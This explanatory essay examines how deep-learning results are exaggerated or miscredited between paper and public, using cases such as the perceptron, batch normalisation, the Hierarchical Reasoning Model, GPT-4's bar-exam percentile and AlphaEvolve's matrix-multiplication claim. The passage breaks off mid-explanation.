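# Credit and hype in the communication of deep-learning research: blogs, courses and the press

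## How a deep-learning result reaches the public

Deep learning is a way of making software by training a neural network on examples. The network consists of simple arithmetic units joined by adjustable numbers called weights. A training program runs the network on an example, compares the output with the right answer and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the network can often handle examples that were not used in training. "Deep" refers to the many layers of units between input and output. Chatbots, image generators and speech recognition all depend on deep learning.

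Researchers publish their results in papers, which few people outside the field read. Everyone else relies on write-ups, meaning any account other than the paper, such as a blog post, press release, news story, course notes or social-media thread. Claims about a result tend to get stronger with retelling, and credit tends to shift from the people who had the idea to those who publicized it.

### What a result looks like

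In an invented example, a group at a university hospital trains a network to spot pneumonia on chest X-rays. The group tests it on a benchmark, a fixed set of problems that researchers use to score and compare their systems. This benchmark has 5,000 scans that doctors have already labelled. The network gets 93% right. That number means little on its own, so the group also tests a baseline, a simpler or earlier method that the new one has to beat. The baseline gets 90%.

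The ablations come next. These are experiments that remove one part of the system to see how much it contributed. The group designed a new kind of layer and also trained the network on unlabelled scans beforehand, an idea it took from an earlier team. Removing the new layer lowers the score by one point, and skipping the training on unlabelled scans lowers it by two.

Stated carefully, the result is that the network beats one older system by three points on scans from a few hospitals, and most of the gain comes from someone else's idea. Accuracy drops to 81% on scans from portable machines, according to an appendix. The result is respectable, but whether the public hears it with these qualifications depends on who passes it on.

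### From preprint to course

The group first posts a preprint, a paper released before (or without) peer review, usually on arXiv, where anyone can read it for free. The authors write for other specialists and gain a public date for their result, citations and perhaps their next job. The preprint still contains almost all the details, but the abstract mentions the 93% and the new layer, while the portable machines appear only in the appendix.

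Then the group submits the paper to a conference, since machine learning's leading venues are mostly conferences rather than journals. A few anonymous reviewers, who are unpaid and have other papers to read, write reviews for the organisers and the authors. They gain some standing in the field and a say in what it accepts. One of them asks for a comparison with a stronger recent baseline, and the three-point lead shrinks to one and a half. The final version reports the smaller lead, but anyone who worked from the preprint still has the old figure.

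The university or company that did the work publishes its own post, often on the day the preprint appears and so months before peer review. A press officer or communications team writes it with the researchers' help, for journalists, donors, customers and possible recruits. They usually cut the baseline first, because "93% accurate" needs no explanation and "three points better than an older network" does. The post can exaggerate the result before any reporter has seen it, and researchers have measured how often this happens in other sciences.

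On social media, researchers, their colleagues and many commentators write about results, and their reward is attention. Pei, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Public Perceptions of Science in Media*, studied what attracts it. They had 2,101 people in the United States and Britain rate 1,506 science news stories for qualities such as importance, surprise and fun, trained models to predict those ratings, and ran the models on posts from the discussion site Reddit. When several posts shared the same story, those framed as more important, surprising or fun drew more votes and comments. Posts that seemed to require specialist knowledge drew fewer. The study covers science in general. A surprising framing can be fair, but it draws votes whether or not it is. A sentence about portable scanners probably makes a post seem harder to read.

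Reporters work to a deadline, write for general readers and have to show an editor why the story matters today. A headline like "AI reads X-rays better than doctors" does that, even if the researchers never compared their system with doctors. Press coverage also tends to leave out earlier work, because being first is much of what makes a result news.

Weeks or months later, an engineer, a student or a professional educator writes an explainer for people who want to understand the method, and gains a reputation and sometimes an income from it. Good explainers restore much of what news coverage left out, especially how the method works. They tend to omit the history, since one idea with one name attached is easier to follow than four teams and a disputed date. A lecturer then borrows the diagram for a slide and credits practice on unlabelled scans to the hospital group, whose paper is widely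 read. This last version may well last longest, because some of the students will go on to teach it.

### Hype, credit and priority

Hype is a claim about a result's novelty, size, reach or importance that goes beyond the evidence, as in the headline about doctors. Underclaiming is the opposite mistake of saying that systems do less than the evidence shows, for instance by citing a three-year-old chatbot's blunders as proof of what current chatbots can't do.

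The history of backpropagation illustrates the remaining terms. Backpropagation calculates how much each weight in a network contributed to an error, and nearly all deep learning uses it. Priority means being the first to find or publish a result. Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, has priority for the modern form of backpropagation, which he set out in a master's thesis in 1970. A rediscovery is a finding of something already published, made without knowledge of the earlier work. Paul Werbos rediscovered backpropagation a year or two after Linnainmaa's thesis. A populariser makes an idea widely known or usable without having originated it, as David Rumelhart and his co-authors did for backpropagation in 1986. Credit is public recognition of who contributed what, so a course that names only the 1986 paper gives all the credit to the popularisers.

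### Publicity before review

In fields where results first appear in journals, including much of medicine, checking normally comes before publicity. Reviewers read the manuscript, the authors revise it, and the journal often sends reporters an advance copy under an embargo, an agreement to hold the story until a set date. Reporters then have a reviewed text and a few days to call outside experts.

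In machine learning, results mostly reach the public before peer review. Preprints go online within days of being finished, and coverage can peak before any reviewer has read the paper. Companies also publish on their own sites, where they choose the tests, the comparisons and the date, and no outside editor can ask for another baseline. Some methods have appeared only in a blog post. Physicists and biologists post preprints too, so the difference between fields is one of degree. The open system also has advantages, because anyone can read the work for free, and rivals can try a method the same week and say publicly that it fails. But their objections reach a smaller audience, which has already heard the original claim.

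### The perceptron, 1958

Publicity of this kind predates the internet. In July 1958 the US Office of Naval Research held a press event in Washington to announce its support for the perceptron, a learning machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had designed at Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo. In the perceptron, an ancestor of today's neural networks, light-sensitive units send signals over fixed, largely random wiring to a middle layer, and only the connections from that layer to the output change with experience. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*, from summer 2026, describes film from the mid-1960s in which a researcher trains the finished machine to sort men's faces from women's. When the machine labels the Beatle George Harrison a woman, the researcher flips a switch marked "wrong".

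Reporters in 1958 saw only a simulation of Rosenblatt's perceptron, run on an IBM 704, a general-purpose computer belonging to the Weather Bureau. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, Olazaran's 1991 doctoral thesis, reproduces the *New York Times* account. The computer received 100 squares, each placed at random on the left or right of a field, and identified the correct side 97 times. Rosenblatt told the paper that the computer had learned the difference after thirty to forty squares.

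Olazaran points out that the task demanded little. The perceptron grouped images by how much they overlapped on its artificial retina, so it could tell squares on the left from squares on the right without recognising that they were squares. If triangles of about the same size had also appeared, with both shapes on either side at random, it could not have told the shapes apart. Rosenblatt (1958) was more hopeful, calculating in his laboratory's magazine that a small perceptron trained on 100 squares and 100 circles would classify a new square or circle correctly with probability 0.85.

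According to the *Times*, the Navy expected its machine, the perceptron, to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence." According to a second report, Rosenblatt promised that it would recognize faces and handwriting, with instant speech translation one difficult step beyond that. *The New Yorker* called the perceptron the first serious rival to the human brain.

Rosenblatt blamed the press. In his 1962 book he compared the reporters to "a pack of happy bloodhounds" and complained of an Oklahoma headline about a Frankenstein monster. His complaint about the headline was fair, but Rosenblatt and official sources also used sweeping language. Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* quotes him on brains that could reproduce on an assembly line and know that they existed. The Office of Naval Research's *Digital Computer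 Newsletter* (1958) announced that he had "successfully demonstrated and proven" the concept of a system able to perceive and identify its surroundings "without any human training or control", though the next paragraph put the pilot model about a year from completion.

Rosenblatt's magazine article opens with the same phrase about training and control, but describes the work behind it only several pages later. An ordinary perceptron, left to itself, eventually gave the same answer to every input. A modified version, in which the strength of the units decays over time, should form sensible classes unaided. For that version, Rosenblatt had a theorem, a simulation program in operation and a machine due within the year. He closed by warning that nobody should expect practical applications soon. A reporter who read only the first page would have seen the promise without these qualifications.

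Marshall Yovits, who managed the perceptron grant for its funder, told Olazaran that a government office needs press releases to keep public support, and that the laboratory in Buffalo also welcomed the attention. Olazaran treats this as a normal part of research, in which large projects need allies outside the laboratory and the scientists who seek them then complain about the resulting stories.

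The publicity's effect on the perceptron is harder to settle. Short histories of the field often say that Rosenblatt oversold his machine, that researchers who favoured rule-based artificial intelligence reacted with justified scorn, and that funding went elsewhere after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons* (1969), a book on what such machines could not do. Olazaran rejects the claim that the scorn was justified. Rosenblatt and his colleagues acknowledged their systems' limits, sometimes insistently, and both camps used rhetoric and competed for funds. Minsky told Olazaran that he and Papert began working on the theory when perceptron groups were seeking money for bigger machines and seemed to be getting nowhere. Papert later admitted to "some hostility in the energy behind the research".

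Publicity contributed to the quarrel. It made Rosenblatt famous, which by one colleague's account irritated Minsky, who had given up on neural networks himself. It also gave Rosenblatt's opponents an easy line of attack. One scientist, speaking anonymously to the historian Pamela McCorduck, remembered him as "a press agent's dream".

Olazaran's best evidence that hype alone did not sink the perceptron is the coverage of Shakey, a robot from the rival, rule-based tradition. In 1970 *Life* magazine ran an excited article about Shakey and quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human within three to eight years. The researchers criticised the article and Minsky denied the quotation, but Olazaran thinks the coverage probably helped the robot's makers win funds. One comparison is weak evidence, and his interviewees were recalling, some thirty years later,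 a fight in which they had taken sides. Still, it makes exaggeration look too simple an explanation for the perceptron's decline.

Later write-ups of the episode have also lost details. *Smithsonian* magazine applies a July 1958 *Times* headline to the room-size Mark I, which Rosenblatt's team had not yet finished. The Conversation's 2024 article *We've been here before* likewise says the *Times* introduced a room-size computer with a new type of circuitry. *The New Yorker*, though enthusiastic, had told its readers in 1958 that nobody had yet built a perceptron. The Conversation also attributes the prediction in *Life* to Minsky without mentioning his denial.

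## Finding out what the experiment showed

Before describing a result, a writer has to know what the researchers measured. The tables, appendices and published code usually show this better than the abstract does, and six checks on the headline number catch most serious problems.

### Six checks

The first thing to check is the test set, because a network can score well on questions that were in its training data, a problem researchers call contamination. A milder version occurs when a team measures its progress on a public test set for months and keeps whichever changes raise the score. Testing on hidden questions that nobody can download guards against both.

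The second check is who did the scoring. Multiple-choice answers leave little room for judgement, but essays require it, and people who mark their own system's essays can be generous without meaning to. If the score comes with a percentile, the writer also needs to know which test-takers the system was compared with.

A new method looks better when it is compared with a weak baseline. Developers may spend weeks tuning their own network's hyperparameters, the settings people choose before training starts, such as how far each correction moves the weights. They may then copy the older method's score from an old paper. Part of the gap between the scores then comes from the extra tuning, which readers can discover by asking how well the baseline was tuned.

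The fourth check is whether the paper includes ablations. Without them, the authors themselves may not know which part of the system produced the gain, even if they confidently name one.

The number of runs matters because training starts from random weights, so the same recipe gives a slightly different score each time. A one-point lead from a single run may be luck. The wording of the prompt can also change a chatbot's score.

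Last, a writer should look for what the authors left out of the headline, such as questions they dropped, tests that went badly or how much computing each answer took. In the invented X-ray study, this check would reveal the portable scanners.

### Four habits that hide the answer

Authors often make these checks harder than they need to be. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), the machine-learning researchers Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt described four habits that cause this. They wrote the essay for a debate workshop at one of the field's main conferences.

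Two of the habits cause the most trouble for someone writing up a result. Authors present a guess about why a method works as established fact, or they credit a new design with a gain that came from somewhere else.

The third habit is "mathiness", a word Lipton and Steinhardt took from the economist Paul Romer. It means mixing formal and informal claims so that the mathematics impresses readers without supporting the argument. Their example is the paper that introduced Adam, a widely used training method. The paper contains a theorem about convex problems, whose surface has a single valley, but people mostly use Adam on neural networks, whose surface is far more rugged. Other researchers later found a mistake in the proof, though Adam still works well in practice. Lipton recalls an experienced colleague telling him, early in his doctorate, that a paper needed more equations because reviewers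 tend to take them as a sign of depth.

The fourth is loose language. In 2017 Andre Esteva and colleagues reported "dermatologist-level" classification of skin cancer. Lipton and Steinhardt objected that the classifier and the dermatologists performed different tasks. Dermatologists must handle whatever cases patients bring, while the classifier had low error only on test images of the same kind as its training images.

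The essay is an argument by researchers in the field. They did not count how often the habits occur, and they say their belief that the habits are spreading is speculation. They also say that a paper with one of these habits is not necessarily bad. They took examples from their own work and from established researchers, to avoid singling out students who could not easily respond.

Lipton and Steinhardt also report objections from early readers. One was that the field may progress faster if papers come out quickly, even if they are messy. The 2012 paper that set off the deep-learning boom, on recognising objects in photographs, combined several techniques without ablations, and some of the techniques later proved unnecessary. Lipton and Steinhardt concede that the ablations were perhaps not worth the delay, since each experiment was so expensive, and add that an ablation is neither necessary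 nor sufficient for understanding a method. They reply that the extra care often takes only a few days, and that anyone who cannot share an idea without breaking the rules should share it anyway. This seems a fair standard for authors, but the writer of a write-up has more reason to say that nobody ran an experiment, because the write-up's readers can't run it themselves.

### Why batch normalisation works

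Batch normalisation is a step that programmers insert between a network's layers. Networks learn from examples in small batches, and the step rescales a layer's outputs to have a standard average and spread across each batch. Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy, then at Google, introduced it in 2015. Nobody seriously disputes that it makes many networks train much faster.

Each layer learns from the output of the layers before it, so its input keeps changing as those layers learn. Ioffe and Szegedy called this "internal covariate shift" and argued that batch normalisation speeds up training by reducing it.

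The account is easy to picture, which probably helped it spread. But as Lipton and Steinhardt point out, Ioffe and Szegedy presented it as technical fact from the abstract onwards without saying how to measure the shift, so readers could not tell what would count against it. In another 2015 paper, three other researchers called it "well known" that internal covariate shift makes deep networks hard to train. The name also caused confusion, because statisticians already used "covariate shift" for cases where the inputs change but the rule connecting inputs to correct answers stays the same.

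In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and three colleagues at MIT tested whether batch normalisation speeds up training by giving layers more stable inputs. They compared an ordinary network, a network with batch normalisation, and a network with random noise added right after each normalisation. The average and spread of the noise changed at every training step, so layers in the noisy network received less stable inputs than those in the ordinary one. If the explanation were right, the noisy network should have lost the benefit, but it trained almost as fast as the network with batch normalisation alone, and faster than the ordinary one.

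Santurkar and her colleagues then measured how much the correction for one layer changes once the layers before it have been updated. They found that batch normalisation often did not reduce the change and sometimes increased it. Their explanation is that the technique smooths the relation between the weights and the error, so that a correction computed at one point remains a good guide for a longer step. They supported this with measurements and with theorems about simplified cases. This is much more support than the original explanation had, though it doesn't rule out other contributing causes.

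A 2015 write-up that reported the faster training from batch normalization would need correcting today only if it presented Ioffe and Szegedy's explanation as fact rather than as their hypothesis. Any lecture notes based on it would then need correcting too.

Steinhardt admits to the same fault. In a 2017 paper, he and his co-authors wrote that data with many dimensions gives an attacker more room, but they ran no experiment on the number of dimensions. The inventors of dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training, handled a guess better. They compared dropout at length with sexual reproduction, but did so in a section headed "Motivation", where few readers would mistake the comparison for a finding.

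### Gains that came from tuning

Research on language modelling, the task of predicting the next word in a text, offers a clear case of misplaced credit. For several years researchers published new network designs, each with a better score than the last. In 2018 Gábor Melis, Chris Dyer and Phil Blunsom tuned old and new designs with equal care, and the LSTM, a type of network that had hardly changed since 1997, scored best. According to Lipton and Steinhardt, the improvements credited to new designs had come from better hyperparameters.

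Each of those papers may have reported its scores correctly, but it compared a well-tuned new network with a badly tuned old one. A reader who checked only the arithmetic would have found nothing wrong. The useful discovery was how to choose the settings, but it got less attention than the designs.

A weak baseline can also make a test look harder than it is. In 2016 Danqi Chen, Jason Bolton and Christopher Manning examined a set of questions about news articles that researchers used to measure reading comprehension. They found that a reader could answer 73% of the questions from a single sentence, and that only 2% required several sentences. Simpler systems then beat the complicated ones that earlier papers had tested on the same questions.

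### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

A more recent case shows how much an outside team can learn by taking a system apart. In June 2025 a Singapore company, Sapient Intelligence, released a network with an unusual design and only 27 million weights, trained on about a thousand examples. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) reported in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* that it scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees two or three pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Two far larger commercial models, OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, had scored 34.5% and 21.2%. Discussion of the network on X drew more than four million views.

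The design, known as HRM, has two modules, which its inventors liken to fast and slow processes in the brain. The low-level module updates its internal state at every step. The high-level module updates only after each block of low-level steps, and its new state then starts the low-level module on another block. With N blocks of T steps each, the network takes N × T low-level steps before it proposes an answer.

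An outer loop repeats this whole procedure. It feeds the network's state back in, and the network refines its answer on each pass until a learned signal ends the loop. During training, the program updates the weights after every pass.

Wang and colleagues compared HRM with a baseline, an ordinary transformer (the standard design behind chatbots) trained with the same setup. They reported that HRM scored more than twice as high on ARC-AGI-1. But by their own description, HRM had both the hierarchy and a learned stopping rule for its repeated passes, and the baseline had neither. Their comparison could not show which of the two mattered, although the paper's title names only the hierarchy.

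The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, then tested HRM itself. Its report, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, gives a score of 32% on 100 hidden tasks, compared with the 41% (by its rounding) that Wang and colleagues had reported on public ones. The foundation called 32% impressive for such a small model. It considered some variation normal because nobody had matched the two sets for difficulty, though it put this drop at the high end. It said a model that had only memorised the public tasks might have fallen to 10% or less.

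HRM's lower score on hidden tasks removes its claimed lead over the big models. Wang and colleagues had compared HRM's score on public tasks with the big models' scores from the official leaderboard, which ranks systems on hidden tasks. On hidden tasks, HRM scored 32%, slightly behind o3-mini's 34.5%. With 100 tasks, that gap is two or three puzzles, too few to rank the two systems.

Konstantin Schürholt, a researcher at the AI laboratory Ndea, then led the ablations. His team changed one component at a time and kept the others fixed.

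| What the team changed | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| An ordinary transformer of equal size in place of the two modules | Within about 5 points of HRM |
| One refinement pass instead of none | 13 points higher |
| Eight passes through the outer loop instead of one | About double |
| A fixed 16 passes instead of the learned stopping signal | Within a few points |
| Training on the 400 target tasks alone instead of 960 tasks | 31% instead of 41% |
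| 300 altered copies of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | Close to the maximum |

So most of the gain came from refining the answer repeatedly, a feature that Wang and colleagues had described but not advertised. The refinement mattered most during training. A network trained with 16 passes but given only one to answer still beat a network trained with one pass by more than 15 points.

The hierarchy contributed little to HRM's performance, and may have contributed even less than the comparison with the transformer showed. The team had not tuned its substitute transformer, and HRM does more computation than a transformer with the same number of weights, which could account for part of the remaining gap.

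The "target tasks" in the table are the puzzles HRM is tested on. HRM trains on the example pairs that come with these puzzles, but never on their answers. ARC Prize found no leak in this, and the benchmark's rules allow it. However, the network identifies each puzzle by a label learned in training, so it cannot attempt a puzzle without one. A reader who heard that HRM "learned to reason from a thousand examples" would probably assume it could attempt a new puzzle.

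Schürholt's team did not have time to run one informative experiment, training a separate network on each puzzle. Their ablations also cover only ARC-AGI. Wang and colleagues also reported nearly perfect results on very hard Sudoku puzzles and large mazes, where their baseline solved almost nothing, and the ARC ablations cannot show what the hierarchy contributes on those tasks.

Later research mostly agrees with the foundation. The strongest evidence comes from *Less is More*, a 2025 paper by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, which replaced HRM's two modules with one network of only 7 million weights, applied repeatedly. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report on that year's contest, this smaller system scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, where HRM had scored 2%. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) also reports that follow-up analyses suggest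 HRM's gains may come largely from the repetition.

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that HRM can fail on a puzzle with only one unknown cell. They trace this to an assumption behind its training method, that the model's internal state settles once it has reached an answer, which sometimes doesn't happen in practice.

The figure of 27 million weights shows that HRM's file is small, but it can mislead readers about how much computation the model does. A network that runs the same weights many times saves memory but still has to do the arithmetic on each run. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) makes this point about the whole family of designs, and adds that on ARC-AGI the system also solves many altered copies of every puzzle and takes a vote. HRM used 1,000 copies per test question.

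Wang and colleagues found that activity in HRM's high-level module was more varied than in its low-level module, by a ratio close to that measured in mouse brains. An untrained copy showed no such difference. They called the finding correlational and left open whether the difference helps the network reason. They were less careful in their abstract, which describes HRM as a "transformative advancement toward universal computation".

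All these scores are now out of date. The commercial models in the comparison date from early 2025, and several newer generations have followed them. On ARC-AGI-2, the best entry in the 2025 contest scored 24%, according to ARC Prize, at about 20 cents a task.

### The perfect score at MIT

HRM's score held up reasonably well under an outside check, but the explanation for it changed. In June 2023, a more startling score failed scrutiny within hours. Fifteen authors, several of them MIT professors, posted a preprint on whether language models could do the coursework for MIT's degrees in mathematics, computer science and electrical engineering. *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models* (2023) introduced 4,550 questions from exams and assignments and tested four models on them. People on X shared it as "GPT-4 scores 100% on MIT EECS Curriculum".

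Three MIT students about to start their final year, Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, read the paper on the morning of Friday 16 June. In *What follows is a critical analysis*, they write that they doubted the method within an hour and realised within two that the questions themselves were suspect. The researchers had said they checked the data by hand.

One problem was contamination from the prompts, not from training. The researchers used few-shot prompting, in which the model sees some solved examples before the question it has to answer. The students found that in a significant portion of the test, the material supplied gave away the answer. Analytics India Magazine also reported that some other questions were incomplete and so impossible to answer, and these alone should have made a perfect score look wrong.

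The scoring was faulty too. GPT-4 graded its own answers against the official solutions, and whenever it marked one wrong, the system tried again with a different prompt. On a multiple-choice question, this amounts to guessing until an answer is marked correct.

The students then began marking answers themselves, with help from volunteers who had doctoral-level expertise. Of the first 96 answers, about 58% were correct and 32% incorrect, and the rest were either mostly correct or answers to invalid questions. The students warned that the marking was unfinished and had not been double-checked. They had asked each question once, without examples or second attempts, so their figure doesn't measure how much the extra prompting might legitimately have raised the score, though it is enough to rule out anything near 100%.

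The students checked the result quickly, although checking is often said to be a job for specialists with time to spare. They had the published data, some knowledge of the courses and a suspicion that the number was too good. A reporter could have had the same suspicion and phoned someone for help with the data and the courses.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

The problem with the bar-exam claim took longer to find, because nobody had given GPT-4 the answers and its score was largely sound. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the test American law graduates take to become lawyers, with a score "around the top 10% of test takers". GPT-4 had scored 298 out of 400, and 270 is enough to pass in most states that use this exam.

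OpenAI's technical report gave sources for GPT-4's percentiles on other exams but not for its percentile on the bar exam. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found a likely source in a footnote to a draft paper by the researchers who had run the test. They had used a chart of results from a recent sitting, which Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023) identifies as the February 2019 exam in Illinois.

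Most law graduates take the bar exam in July. Most people who take it in February have already failed it once, and they score much lower. Eric Martínez, then a doctoral student at MIT, kept GPT-4's reported score and changed only the test-takers he compared it with.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, February | 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
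| Illinois, July | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

These are all estimates. The organisation that writes the exam does not release percentiles, so for the last two rows Martínez assumed that scores follow a bell curve and worked out its centre and width from published averages and pass rates. His paper also gives two figures for GPT-4's percentile among those who passed, the 48th in the abstract and the 45th in the results section.

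The right row depends on the claim a writer wants to support. The last row fits a claim about lawyers, since people who never passed are not lawyers. First-time takers are the natural group for a claim about law graduates. The February group doesn't fit any obvious claim about GPT-4's ability.

Martínez also checked the score itself. He ran 50 trials on the multiple-choice half, where the original team had run 18, and got 75.6% correct against their 75.7%. The prompt affected the score more than chance did. A bare request to answer the question gave 70.9%, and a prompt with worked examples gave 79.5%.

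The essays, which carried half the marks, were weaker evidence. Some of the original authors graded them without the official rubric or the training that bar examiners receive. They compared the essays with sample answers from Maryland whose own marks were unknown. Independent lawyers who graded some essays without knowing who wrote them gave equal or higher marks, which is somewhat reassuring, though they had no rubric either. Martínez estimated that the essay marks would have to be very wrong for GPT-4 to have failed. Its percentile is more sensitive to grading errors, because many candidates have similar scores.

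Original researchers Daniel Martin Katz and Michael Bommarito told Reuters that they stood by the 90th percentile despite his correction. They called it conservative because they had set aside GPT-4's high essay marks and used pre-pandemic results, and the pandemic may have hurt later students' preparation. Neither point addresses the objection to using February results.

The final version of *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) has a more defensible headline claim. It reports a score of about 297 points, well above every state's pass mark, and gives no percentile in the abstract. Katz and colleagues also asked OpenAI to check whether the exam questions had been in GPT-4's training data, and OpenAI found none there. Outsiders could not repeat the check, so that part of the result relies on OpenAI's word.

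The corrected figures describe a model from 2023, and citing the 15th percentile as evidence about current systems understates what they can do. Descrybe's *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on Legal Reasoning* (March 2026) reported that three general-purpose chatbots each missed between 13 and 23 of 200 bar questions, or got roughly 88% to 94% right. Descrybe sells a competing product and designed the test, so any bias in it probably didn't favor the chatbots.

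Essays have improved as well. Law professors at the University of Maryland give models the final exams they write for their students and grade all the answers on the same curve. GPT-4-turbo's answers would have earned grades from B+ to D, the professors report in TaxProf Blog's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)* (2025). Three semesters later, OpenAI's o3 earned three A+s, and its lowest grade was a B. In 2026, GPT-5.5 did no better than o3 and may have done worse, according to ABA Journal's *Is AI getting better at law school exams?*. With only a few exams from one school, we can't tell whether the models have stopped improving or whether the best answers already get top marks, leaving no room for higher scores.

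Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) found a similar result when they compared AI with practising academics. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, professors judged answers to questions about contract law without knowing who or what had written them. Sixteen professors made nearly 3,000 comparisons and preferred the AI's answer in 75% of them, according to Boing Boing's *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds*. They flagged 3.5% of the AI answers as potentially misleading or harmful, against 12% of their colleagues' answers. The blind grading and expert judges avoid two of the weaknesses of the 2023 essay scores. The title also makes the comparison group clear, so a reporter is unlikely to get it wrong.

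## Checking whether the result is new

Researchers can measure a result correctly and still be wrong to call it new. Novelty is harder to check than a score, because a paper can't list the earlier work that its authors missed.

It helps writers to settle first what kind of novelty they are claiming. A new result is something nobody had established before. A new proof or method reaches a known result in a different way, and a new application applies known tools to a problem where nobody had tried them. A result can also be a rediscovery, as backpropagation was more than once after 1970. Any of these can be useful, but write-ups tend to call them all firsts. In the invented X-ray study, training on unlabelled scans is at most a new application, because an earlier team had the idea.

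### Searching without the new name

Researchers usually name what they invent, and earlier work won't contain the new name. The search should therefore start from a description of the result that leaves the name out. Suppose the hospital group calls its layer GlanceNet. A plain description would be that the layer uses a small copy of the scan to select which regions to process at full size. An engineer who has worked on face detection might recognise that method at once.

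The next step is to search for the same result using the terms of other fields and earlier decades, since statisticians, physicists and engineers often have their own names for it. The closest papers lead to others through their references and through later papers that cite them. A specialist may already know the answer, and a specific question such as "Has anyone trained a layer to choose image regions this way?" is better than "Is this new?", which is easy to answer with a polite yes.

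A search can find an earlier paper but can't prove that none exists. Calling a method "the first" is a claim about everything ever published, including work in languages the authors can't read. Authors who have searched properly can instead write "we know of no earlier method that does this", and preferably say where they looked.

Machine learning has its own example of a name that hid earlier work. Older textbooks taught that as a model grows, its error on new examples falls and then rises, because a large model starts to memorise chance details in its training data. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and three colleagues described how the error peaks when the model is just big enough to fit every training example, then falls again as the model grows further, sometimes lower than before. They named the curve "double descent", and the name became widely used.

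In 2020 Marco Loog and colleagues replied with a short letter, *A brief prehistory of double descent*. Physicists and pattern-recognition researchers had described the peak in simple models from 1989 onwards, and some had called it "peaking", so a search for "double descent" would have missed their work. Belkin and his co-authors answered in a letter that readers should look beyond the peaking phenomenon, and they had a point. The peak was a rediscovery, but they had also traced the whole curve in several kinds of modern model and used it to explain why very large networks work, contrary to the textbooks. A fair write-up would credit them with that work and with the name "double descent".

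### How far back papers cite

Following references works less well for finding older work when papers mostly cite recent ones. Several studies have measured this tendency in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech. *Forgotten Knowledge* (2023) examined the age of citations and called the neglect of older work "citational amnesia". Many of the past decade's most cited papers drew their references from a narrow span of years, and their many readers may have learned to do the same.

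Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, checked whether language researchers were unusual in favouring recent work. They examined the reference lists of about 300,000 papers from 15 fields, posted to arXiv between 2013 and 2022. In the AI fields, including computer vision and machine learning, the average age of a cited work fell from more than 12 years to less than 7. Language research followed the same trend. *Citation Amnesia* (2024) extended the comparison to 20 fields, some non-quantitative, and the years 1990 to 2023. It also notes that mathematics and physics showed no such drift in Nguyen and Eger's data.

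Nguyen and Eger don't think the word "bias" fits, because they see the trend as a by-product of fields producing new knowledge at ever shorter intervals. Some arithmetic supports them. If a field's output grows at a steady rate, the average age of everything it has published is roughly one divided by that rate, or about 12 years at 8% annual growth and 7 years at 14%. If a field's growth rose from 8% to 14%, authors who picked references from it at random would produce the whole decline without neglecting anything. Nobody picks references at random, but the averages alone can't show whether authors are forgetting older work or the field is growing faster.

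Whatever the cause, reference lists now reach back fewer years, so someone checking a novelty claim may have to follow several citations to get from a 2022 paper to one from 1989. This makes it more important to search using older terms.

### Multiplying 4×4 matrices

In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score each version, and the best versions are used in the next round. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) reported in *AlphaEvolve* that a search program developed this way had found a procedure for multiplying two 4×4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications. They called it "the first improvement, after 56 years, over Strassen's algorithm in this setting".

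A matrix is a grid of numbers, and running a neural network consists largely of multiplying matrices. Each entry of the product combines a row of the first matrix with a column of the second. For two 4×4 matrices, this takes four multiplications for each of the 16 entries, or 64 in total. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix is also a 2×2 grid of 2×2 blocks, so using his method on the blocks and again inside them takes 7 × 7, or 49, multiplications.

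The claim is that 48 multiplications are enough to multiply two 4×4 matrices. Mathematicians could already do that before Strassen's algorithm. *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result*, a post on MaplePrimes, a forum for users of the Maple mathematics software, works through a formula from Shmuel Winograd's 1968 paper that needs 48. In 1970 Abraham Waksman reduced the number to 46 for number systems that allow division by two. *Matrix multiplication update* (2022), on the mathematics blog cp4space, called Winograd's method "little-known" in the same sentence that gave 49 as the best general figure.

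Winograd's formula saves multiplications by reusing some of the products. When two 4×4 matrices are multiplied, each entry of the result is the sum of two expressions of the form a₁b₁ + a₂b₂, where the a's come from a row of the first matrix and the b's from a column of the second. The formula computes each expression by multiplying (a₁ + b₂) by (a₂ + b₁), which gives a₁a₂ + a₁b₁ + b₂a₂ + b₂b₁, and then subtracting a₁a₂ and b₁b₂. Each subtracted product involves only one matrix, so a computer can calculate it once and reuse it along a whole row or column of the result. This takes eight multiplications for the subtracted products from the first matrix, eight for those from the second and two for each of the sixteen entries, or 48 in total.

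The subtraction leaves a₁b₁ + b₂a₂, with the second product in the wrong order. Numbers commute, meaning the order of multiplication makes no difference, but matrices don't.

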